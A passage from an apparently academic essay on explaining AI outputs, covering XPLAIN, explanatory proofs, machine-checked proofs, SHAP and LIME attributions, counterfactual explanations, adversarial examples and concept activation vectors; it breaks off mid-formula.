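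When a physician types "why?", XPLAIN looks up the current step in this record and turns the goal, the causes and the method into English.

The improvement shows in the programs' answers when a physician asks why they requested a laboratory value. When the old Advisor asked for the calcium level, it replied that its top goal was to begin therapy, one step was to check sensitivities, and it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. When the new program asked for the potassium level, it replied that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity. It added that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. When it then asked for the calcium level, it gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

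The new program could also describe what it had done for a particular patient. In one case the calcium level was 13, above a threshold of 11, so the program multiplied a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The old Advisor could also report such steps, but it could not give the reason for them, which is that calcium increases automaticity.

XPLAIN's answers explain both the model and the world. The statement about potassium is true or false regardless of what any program does, and it is faithful because the writer used that fact to produce the check. Swartout contrasts this with canned text, which programmers write in advance and attach to parts of a program. Canned text could state the same medical facts and so meet the content requirement, but if someone changed the program without updating the text, the answer would no longer match what the program did.

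Writing down the causes also exposed a medical mistake. The old Advisor counted myxedema, a thyroid disease, among the conditions that make patients more sensitive to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the new principle, which required the effects of the finding and the drug to add together. Swartout's team went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The program therefore needed to adjust its estimate of how fast the drug leaves the body.

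Swartout did very little formal testing. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the old Advisor and asked questions aloud, which he tried to answer. He recorded the sessions but did not formally analyse them. The users' questions seemed to fall into three types: how the program worked, why its actions were justified, and what its own questions meant. XPLAIN addresses the first two. Swartout prints the old and new answers for comparison, but reports no experiment in which physicians judged them or used them to make better decisions. The new program was also incomplete, because it could not yet assess whether the treatment was working.

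### Proofs that show why

In medicine, a rule can leave out facts about bodies and drugs. A mathematical theorem, by contrast, follows from axioms and definitions, and nothing causes it to be true. Many mathematicians still think that some proofs show why a theorem holds, while others show only that it does. If they are right, an explanation doesn't always have to cite causes.

For example, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One can prove this by induction. The formula is correct for n = 1. If it is correct for some number n, then adding the next number gives

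n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

which is what the formula gives for n + 1. So it is correct for every n. This proof leaves no gaps, but one needs the formula before one can start, and the proof does not reveal where the formula comes from.

A different proof starts with the numbers from 1 to n in a row and the same numbers underneath in reverse order. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row adds up to half of that, n(n + 1)/2.

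The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property of something in the theorem. Changing the property shows how the result changes. In the second proof, this property could be the even spacing of the numbers. The method also works for 3, 7, 11 and 15, where every column adds up to 18 and the sum is half of 4 × 18, or 36. It does not work for the squares 1, 4 and 9, because their columns add up to 10, 8 and 10.

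Philip Kitcher thought that explanations unify. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, describes this as bringing a range of phenomena under a single argument schema. The pairing proof does this on a small scale, because it covers every evenly spaced list.

Marc Lange holds that a proof can explain a striking feature of a theorem, such as a symmetry, by deriving it from a similar feature of the problem. He also argues that proofs by induction generally do not explain the theorems they prove. An induction that usually starts at n = 1 could just as well start at n = 5 and work both up and down. If both proofs were explanatory, the case of 1 would help explain the case of 5, and vice versa. Lange rejects this because explanations cannot be circular.

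Philosophers still disagree about all three accounts, but none requires an explanatory proof to contain information about anything outside mathematics. If any of them is right, a system with only axioms and definitions may have everything it needs to explain a theorem.

### Proofs checked by machine

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) describes a definition of proof that David Hilbert proposed about a hundred years ago. A proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". Both proofs of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n can be written this way, and the definition does not distinguish between them. Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to check proofs, likewise tests only whether each step follows. When Lean accepts a proof, that is strong evidence that the theorem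 holds, but not that the proof shows why.

This difference became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released a 166-page proof, written by one of its models, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it might advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

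A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written proof, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the computer had checked a different argument from the one people were studying for insight.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, 42 per cent have a complete Lean certificate. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs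 and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Mathematicians have commented mostly unfavourably on how much the manuscripts explain. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its writer tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, quotes Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London whose research was affected by one of OpenAI's proofs. He was glad that someone had solved the problem but did not know whether anybody understood the proof. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, said that it matters to know why an answer is correct as well as what it is. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics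 as experts warn against sharing research* reports a worry that mathematicians may be unable to build on results without clear working.

Some reactions were warmer. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had obtained the release's result on the Riemann hypothesis would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. He was praising the achievement, though, and people had edited that paper to make it easier to read. Marcus du Sautoy placed great value on just knowing that something is true. He told the Financial Times that AI had helped him settle a conjecture after 40 years of work, and that he might otherwise have died without knowing the answer.

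Later proofs could be checked but were even harder to understand. OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the result in November. They had checked that the formal statement in Lean matched the problem, but wrote "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a day later the organization that develops Lean had "full confidence" in the proof.

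The evidence on explanatory value consists mainly of remarks made to journalists within weeks of the releases. These remarks also conflate two complaints. One is that bad writing hides a proof's explanatory idea, in which case Gómez-Serrano's rewriting would help. The other is that the proof is a long calculation with no such idea, in which case only a different proof would help. Neither complaint is about the machine lacking knowledge of the world. People did need knowledge from outside the formal system to check that a Lean statement expressed the intended problem, but this was knowledge of what the problem meant.

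Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, hopes that research on how programmers understand software could help people understand such proofs, since a proof in Lean is also a kind of program. Swartout's work suggests that recording the goals behind each step might help. XPLAIN could justify the Advisor's steps because it kept such a record, and the finished code alone would not have been enough. OpenAI published summaries of its model's attempts for only ten of the 372 families.

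### Trained models as mathematics

Buijsman argues that trained models are mathematical objects too, so explaining their outputs is closer to explaining a piece of mathematics than to explaining a physical event. The function that training produces is not tied to any particular computer. Other philosophers have described a neural network's processing of a mammogram as a series of causal processes. Buijsman agrees that there are causal processes in the computer, but he thinks people who ask about a model's output want to understand the function, and strictly speaking there are no causes within a function.

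He keeps much of Woodward's account of explanation but drops the requirement that explanations be causal. On his view, we explain an output by showing how it would have differed with another input, other internal parameters or other training data. Claims about how a result would have differed are puzzling in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Some philosophers deal with this by considering impossible worlds. With a trained model, we can usually enter a different input and look at the result.

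If Buijsman is right, an explanation of the pneumonia model may need no more knowledge of the world than Clancey's rule about adequate administration does. The model's formula serves as the definition, and together with a patient's features it is enough to explain a low score.

Without causes, it is harder to say why explanations run in only one direction. One can often use an output to calculate an input that would have produced it, just as one can use the length of a flagpole's shadow to calculate the flagpole's height. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model must have the input before it can compute the output, so the input explains the output and not the reverse.

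This answer does not cover explanations by constraint, a type that Lange describes, in which a mathematical fact rules out certain possibilities. Buijsman's example is a theorem about fairness. Suppose that more women than men carry a certain disease, and a test estimates each person's risk. Apart from special cases, the test must have at least one of three defects:

- its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex;
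- it gives healthy people of one sex a higher average risk than healthy people of the other;
- it gives carriers of one sex a higher average risk than carriers of the other.

The theorem explains why developers who remove one of these defects find another. It involves no steps that a computer must run in order, so Buijsman accepts that the direction of this explanation must come from something else. The theorem is pure mathematics, but applying it to a real test also requires knowing that the disease is more common in one sex.

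## Feature attributions computed from the model and its data

On Buijsman's view, a trained model's formula can be enough to explain its output, but nobody can follow the formula of a large neural network. Researchers therefore often summarize the formula with a feature attribution, a set of numbers that divides the model's output among its input features. Two of the best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, need only some data and the ability to run the model.

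### A simple model for one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. To explain a model's output for one patient, LIME does the following:

1. It invents many artificial patients by randomly changing the real patient's features.
2. It runs the model on each of them and records the outputs.
3. It gives each artificial patient a weight, which is larger the more the artificial patient resembles the real one.
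4. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features.

If f is the original model, g the simple one and w(z) the weight of an artificial patient z, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

The coefficients of g are the attribution. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, quote an example from the original LIME paper in which a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME reports that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counted against it.

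LIME works well on the simplest models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that it recovers the coefficients of a linear model. With a more complicated model, the result depends on which artificial patients LIME generates and how close they must be to the real patient. For data in tables, the standard software changes each feature separately, so it can combine values that rarely or never occur together, such as "male" and "pregnant".

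### Dividing an output with Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, borrows an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they win together. He imagined the players joining one at a time and gave each player the average of what they add across all possible orders. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output.

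The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The value v(S) is the output one would expect knowing only the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, so

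φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies a certain list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the total. But his proof takes v as given, and a model with two inputs cannot run on one. Somebody has to decide what to put in place of the features left out. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing this:

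- **Independent filling** draws the missing values from the data as a whole, whatever the known values are.
- **Conditional filling** draws them from cases that have the same known values.

Either choice adds an assumption about the world. Independent filling treats the features as unrelated, so it may combine a very large waist with a very low body weight. Conditional filling requires an estimate of how the features vary together, which people often make by assuming that the data follow a normal distribution. Both also depend on whose data they use. A loan applicant with an average income gets no credit or blame for it when the data come from all applicants, but the same income might count against the applicant if the data came only from people who received loans.

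### One function, two attributions

A small example, adapted from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a model has two features but ignores one of them:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Both features have a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, so someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should expect x₁ to be 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the expected outputs are:

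| Known features | Independent filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Independent filling gives

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

and conditional filling gives

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6

φ₂ = ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4

Both attributions add up to 1, the difference between the output and its average. But conditional filling gives x₂ 40 per cent of the credit, even though the model computed the output without it. The two methods would agree if the correlation were 0, and conditional filling would divide the credit equally if it were 1.

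### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think that only independent filling is correct. They distinguish a person's real characteristics, which may change together, from the numbers someone enters into a program, which can be changed one at a time. Independent filling calculates what would happen to the program's output, on average, if someone changed one number and left the rest alone. On this reading, it does not imply that the features are unrelated in the world, and the only causal knowledge it requires is that a program's inputs cause its output.

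Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling, but their software used independent filling as an approximation because conditional filling is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was actually the correct method, and warned others not to "improve" it. They also tested both methods on linear models, and independent filling came much closer to the true attributions. This is weak evidence because they took the true attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what independent filling gives for a linear model.

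Chen, Lundberg and colleagues argue that whether an attribution should be true to the model or to the data depends on its purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model, so the attribution should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares little about any particular model, so the attribution should be true to the data.

For the first purpose, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict who would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by attribution and changed up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent filling. They explain that conditional filling can give credit to features the model does not use, and changing those features has no effect.

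For the biological purpose, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and made up a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. They found more of the 40 genes by ranking with conditional filling than with independent filling, because the conditional ranking also gave credit to genes the lasso had dropped. They got a similar improvement by keeping independent filling and switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

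Conditional filling can give credit to a feature that the model never received. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index (BMI) to the explanation, it received a share of the credit. They suggest this could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature its designers left out. But it could also produce the mistake in Rudin's example, where someone wrongly concludes that a black box used race.

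An attribution can also be true to the data without explaining the world. The share of 0.4 for x₂ would be the same whether x₂ causes x₁, x₁ causes x₂ or something else causes both. In the gene experiment, a gene can receive credit merely because its activity rises and falls with that of a gene that matters. A list of such genes is useful for deciding what to test in the laboratory, but it does not yet explain why the drug works.

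### A feature that only removes noise

Even a perfectly accurate model can have an attribution that misleads people. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also changes with age, so a model can use a patient's age to correct the reading. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce this kind of case to three equations:

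outcome = z, where z is 1 or −1

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

In the medical example, z is 1 for people with the disease and −1 for everyone else, x₁ is blood pressure, and d is the part of it that is due to age. The outcome and d are unrelated, so x₂ alone is no better than guessing. But the best model is

x₁ − x₂ = (z + d) − d = z

which is always right. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, as large as the weight of x₁ apart from the sign. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in another feature.

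Suppose that d is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2, and take a healthy older person with z = −1 and d = 2. The features are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the model's output is −1. Independent filling attributes 1 to blood pressure and −2 to age. Conditional filling attributes −0.5 to each. A blood pressure of 1 is equally likely to belong to a sick person with d = 0 or a healthy one with d = 2, and also knowing the age shows that this person is healthy.

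A doctor who sees the −2 would probably infer that older people are less likely to have this disease, or even that ageing protects against it. Both conclusions are false, because the disease is equally common at every age. But among people with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less likely to have it. To infer this from the attribution, the doctor has to know that age and the disease both affect blood pressure. A doctor who already knows that age is irrelevant might instead reject a model that is always right.

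Haufe and colleagues describe a similar problem with hiring. A model might give weight to an applicant's sex to correct another feature for an irrelevant difference between men and women, but an auditor who sees that weight may suspect discrimination.

Removing a feature to see whether the predictions get worse is a common way to check attributions, but it does not catch these mistakes. Removing x₂ does make the predictions worse, so the check confirms that x₂ is important. Reading the model directly doesn't catch them either, even though the weights of 1 and −1 are visible. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about generalized additive models, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

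Wilming and colleagues calculated what several popular methods do in a more general version of this example, and most of the methods assigned importance to the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that methods had the same weakness in a benchmark on artificial data. One method that avoids this weakness measures how each feature separately varies with the model's output. In this example it gives x₂ a score of 0, which is correct if the question is what predicts the disease. But this method can miss features that matter only in combination. If an outcome depends on whether two coins land the same way up, neither coin predicts the outcome on its own.

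Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the combinations without giving credit to suppressors. In their example, a patient has breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + U

G is the glucose reading, C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise. A large breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has diabetes, but it offers another explanation for a high glucose reading. Ordinary Shapley values computed from such data therefore make it seem that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Martin and Haufe change the formula to treat the features already in S as if someone had set their values from outside. Setting the glucose level this way gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets an attribution of 0. Glucose still gets credit, and the calculation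 still uses breakfast to interpret the glucose reading.

This correction requires knowing which variables affect which, and the data do not generally contain that information. Martin and Haufe supply it as a causal graph, which they say often takes expert knowledge, and they assume that no hidden factor influences several of the variables. Even then, the result does not explain why a patient has diabetes. The corrected attribution gives most of the credit to a high glucose reading, although in the equation diabetes raises glucose, not the reverse. The reading is good evidence of diabetes, just as a flagpole's shadow is good evidence of its height.

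### What an attribution reveals about a complex model

These examples use tiny models, but people mostly want attributions for large ones. Günther and colleagues ask what someone learns about a model from an attribution for a single case. Suppose the recipient knows what type of model it is and what it predicted for one patient. Many functions would fit these facts, and the attribution rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call it informative if

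R(functions that fit the prediction and the attribution) < R(functions that fit the prediction)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If the attribution does not lower R, the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as the original set could.

They proved that SHAP with independent filling is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests on their features. A patient's Shapley values depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the patient. A deep enough tree can give almost any outputs for the remaining cases. If the recipient knows that the tree has at most a certain depth, the same attribution becomes informative, because the tree then has too few branches to produce every pattern of outputs.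 They proved similar results for gradients, which measure how steeply a model's output changes near a case, and they class LIME as an approximate gradient method.

Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard for informative attributions. In generalized additive models, SHAP recovers exactly what each feature's term contributed to a patient's score. Yet if the terms are deep trees, Günther and colleagues still count the attribution as uninformative, because it reveals too little about other patients. Every real tree has finite depth, and the theorems do not establish how deep is too deep. Günther and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot yet measure how much information an attribution carries. They have shown that a recipient who knows nothing about how simple a model is cannot rely on one attribution to predict how the model will treat anyone else, but they have not shown that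 attributions for complex models are false. The missing knowledge is about the model, and a developer could supply some of it by disclosing how simple the model is or how much its attributions vary between similar cases.

Haufe and colleagues summarize a controlled study with images that gives another reason for caution. Attribution methods mostly highlighted eye-catching parts of a picture, whether those parts carried information about the right answer, were irrelevant to it, or had never appeared during training.

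### The defence that attributions answer a narrower question

Defenders of attributions can reply that many of these criticisms judge attributions by a purpose they were never meant to serve. Independent filling measures how a program's output depends on the numbers entered. For f = x₁, the attributions of 1 and 0 are exactly right. In the suppressor example, the program really does subtract x₂, so an explanation of the model that left x₂ out would be unfaithful. Haufe and colleagues propose crediting a feature only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. This is a sensible requirement for learning about diseases, but the wrong one for describing how x₁ − x₂ produces its output.

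Günther and colleagues consider a related defence, that an attribution should be judged only as an account of one decision. They reply that the methods calculate an attribution from the model's behaviour in other cases, so any attribution is hard to assess in isolation. This reply does not refute the defence, since a number can be a correct average over other cases even if nobody can reconstruct those cases from it.

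The defence is convincing as long as people keep to the narrow question, but that question is narrower than it looks. A program might output 1 if a loan applicant has both a job and collateral, and 0 otherwise. If half of all applicants have a job, half have collateral, and the two are unrelated, the average output is 0.25. The output for an applicant who has both is 0.75 above that average, and this difference is split equally, so each feature gets 0.375. Yet if this applicant lost the job, the output would fall by 1. The attribution is correct as Shapley defined it, but it does not measure the difference the job makes to this applicant's output.

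The defence also doesn't help anyone who wants to know about the world. Haufe and colleagues list the purposes for which people recommend these methods, including scientific discovery and finding treatments that would change a patient's outcome. An attribution fails the content requirement for these purposes because it leaves out how the features and the outcome affect each other. A recipient who knows how they do can use the numbers as clues, as a lung specialist can use the asthma term. The objection that these systems lack world knowledge therefore succeeds against attributions as explanations of diseases or defaults, but it has little force against them as explanations of a model. People who want to understand a model most often lack a clear statement of what the numbers compare.

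## Counterfactual explanations and the need for meaningful concepts

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. This makes the comparison explicit, whereas people often have to work out what the numbers in an attribution compare. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, a bank refuses someone a loan because their annual income is £30,000, but would have granted it if their income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this information without knowing anything about the bank's model. Wachter and colleagues hope it will help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time.

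### Finding the nearest different case

The idea of counterfactual explanation comes from the philosophy of knowledge. If somebody trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, and would not trust him otherwise, his star sign explains the trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Wachter and colleagues point out that such statements describe only what a belief depends on, so people can make them without knowing what causes what. They treat a model's output the same way.

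To find a counterfactual explanation, they keep the model f fixed and look for a changed input x′ that minimizes

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual input, y′ is the output the person would have preferred, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term is large when the model's output for x′ misses y′. The computer repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

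d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how much the feature usually varies, so a £1,000 change in income counts for less where incomes differ widely. Using the sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, so the result fits into a short sentence.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam result. A prediction of 0 is average. The network predicted −0.77 for one Black student, and they asked what would have had to be different for it to predict 0:

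| Distance | Grade average | Exam result | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Actual student) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, adjusted for spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for spread | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unadjusted distance mostly changed the grade average, because grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam results. For another student, it produced a grade average of 8.4. The search also treated race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black, as an ordinary number at first, and it changed this student's race to −0.3. Wachter and colleagues then allowed only 0 and 1. In a second example, about diabetes, they kept each feature within the range found in the training data. So even this method needs a little knowledge of which values are possible in the world.

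The table shows that the prediction for this student depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, but that doesn't show that their predictions were independent of race. The same network was used for both groups, and a counterfactual mentions only some of the features that matter.

In the diabetes example, one woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. This describes the network and does not imply that changing her insulin would change her health. Wachter and colleagues deliberately use no causal model, partly because accurate ones are hard to build. They accept that a causal model might eventually help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, but argue that counterfactual explanations can be useful without one.

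### The same formula produces adversarial examples

When people apply the same search to images, they usually get something much less helpful. It changes the picture so slightly that nobody can see the difference, yet the network confidently gives it a wrong label. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example and have studied it since 2014, mostly as a weakness that attackers could exploit. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write both searches as a single problem:

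minimize d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x)

Changes too small to see can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the pixels with positive weights become brighter by 0.02 and the others darker by 0.02, the total rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which could easily be enough to change the label.

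Researchers disagree about whether this is why real networks fail. Freiesleben (2020) reviews several rival accounts in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. One of them, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that networks rely on patterns that people don't use but that do predict the right label in the training data. If so, an adversarial example reveals something true about the data, though people have no word for it.

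Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they gave two reasons why it fails to explain. First, researchers who make adversarial examples use unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many pixels. Second, the altered pictures seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not show a possible world.

Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They answer the first by citing experiments in which Su and colleagues changed only one pixel and still got the network to give a wrong label in most cases. People can see this change, and it could hardly involve fewer features, but it explains nothing to them. They answer the second by pointing out that manipulated pictures are common. Adversarial images have also fooled networks after researchers printed them and photographed the prints with cheap cameras.

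Browne and Swift argue that this leaves the meaning of the changed quantities. People understand income, grade average and body-mass index, and can judge them as reasons. They can't judge the redness of one pixel this way, and the features that make a picture look like a building are scattered over many pixels. Browne and Swift conclude that "there can be no explanation without semantics", where semantics means the relation between a sign and what it stands for. They don't require the meaningful quantity to be a good reason. A counterfactual showing that a hiring model would have chosen a man explains the decision and also gives people grounds to reject it.

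Their argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as their list of alternatives. It also supports a narrower conclusion than their slogan. If changing one pixel changes the label, a statement about that pixel faithfully explains the model, but it fails because people cannot connect it to anything they know about buildings. This is a version of the recipient requirement, and it does not require the network to know what a building is.

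### Mistakes, and who recognizes them

Freiesleben looks for the difference elsewhere. He imagines an image classifier that never makes a mistake. Starting from a handwritten 3, one could still search for the nearest image with a different label and find, say, a similar-looking 9. That image is a counterfactual, but it cannot be an adversarial example because the classifier is right about it. He therefore gives two definitions:

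- A counterfactual to x is an input c with f(c) ≠ f(x), where no other input with a different output is closer to x.
- An adversarial to x is an input a with f(a) ≠ f(x) and d(a, x) < ε, where f(a) is also different from the true label of a.

The number ε is how far from x the attacker is willing to go. An adversarial example does not have to be the nearest input that changes the network's output, since a slightly more distant one can fool the network just as well. But a counterfactual has to be the nearest, because a more distant input can include changes that weren't needed. Suppose a woman would get a loan with a higher salary. An input with the higher salary and her sex changed to male would also get the loan, but it would wrongly suggest that her sex had made a difference.

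Freiesleben also gives examples that seem to contradict Browne and Swift. A loan applicant might get her loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, but he counts the false application as an adversarial example. Conversely, researchers have produced altered images of digits that make sense to people. One pair shows that a network relies on a line at the lower left to tell a 6 from a 5.

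These cases show that meaningful features do not distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. But they do little to weaken Browne and Swift's claim about explanation. The false form explains the bank's decision quite well, because it shows that pets affect the model's output. The altered digit helps because the viewer supplies the concept, seeing a line where the network received 784 brightness values. Freiesleben himself agrees that the difference is "semantic in nature".

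Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example requires a mistake, but the formula contains no true label, so the formula alone cannot separate adversarial examples from helpful counterfactuals. Human experts usually provide the true label, but some inputs have none because the experts disagree or the input is unrealistic. Freiesleben suggests that a causal model might replace the experts in some cases. A change to a causally irrelevant feature, such as the number of pets, would then count as adversarial if it altered the decision. But he warns that such models are extremely hard to obtain and may be the wrong way to describe pixels.

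Freiesleben also distinguishes between explaining a model and explaining the world when he discusses counterfactuals. A counterfactual that is true of a model may still fail in practice. An applicant who spends five years raising her salary may find that the bank now refuses her because of her age. If an attacker prints a doctored digit on a parcel, the post office's camera may record it differently. In his view, the two kinds of explanation coincide only when a model perfectly matches the process it represents.

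### Whether networks can have meaningful parts

Browne and Swift hoped that researchers would find meaningful concepts inside networks. A network might label a picture "building", for example, when it would have said "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Walid Saba of Northeastern University argues that this cannot work. His argument has three premises:

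1. There is no explanation without semantics.
2. There is no semantics unless one can take a compound apart into the components that produced it.
3. Nobody can do this with the compounds in a deep neural network.

He takes the first premise from Browne and Swift and the other two from a 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Symbolic programs, he notes, keep a structure that shows how they assembled a result. To show that networks do not, he considers a neuron with two inputs:

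output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights produce an output of 0.87. Even if the weights are known to be 0.5 and 0.37, the inputs could have been 1 and 1, or 1.74 and 0.

A network's inputs cannot always be calculated from its output, but explaining the output does not require this. Once training has fixed the weights, anyone who runs the network can record what went into each neuron. Similarly, a total of 12 could come from 7 and 5 or from 8 and 4, but someone who saw the 7 and the 5 can explain the total.

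Saba's argument also uses "semantics" in two senses. Browne and Swift say that a neuron means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably goes with whiskers. A neuron can meet this standard even if its output doesn't reveal its inputs. Saba's second premise requires a much stricter sense, so he cannot combine it with their slogan unless he also defends the slogan in that sense. He grants that groups of hidden units usually represent some noticeable feature, such as a cat's whiskers, so experiments would have to settle whether researchers can identify these features.

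In 2020, Browne and Swift had mixed evidence on whether individual neurons represent meaningful concepts. Olah and colleagues had found a neuron that responds to golf balls, tennis balls, footballs and baseballs, which is close to the human category of sports balls. They had also found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. Neurons with a clear meaning seemed to be the exception. Concepts might instead correspond to combinations of neurons, but the number of possible combinations is essentially infinite.

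### Looking for concepts and naming them

The activity of one network layer is a list of numbers called activations, and a combination of neurons is a direction in the space of such lists. Researchers have several ways to look for directions that match human concepts.

A concept activation vector starts from a concept that a person has chosen, such as stripes. The researcher runs the network on pictures of striped things and on random pictures, and records the activations in one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups, and the direction v at right angles to its boundary represents stripes. To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", the researcher calculates how the network's zebra score z would change if the activations a moved slightly in that direction:

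S = ∇z(a) · v

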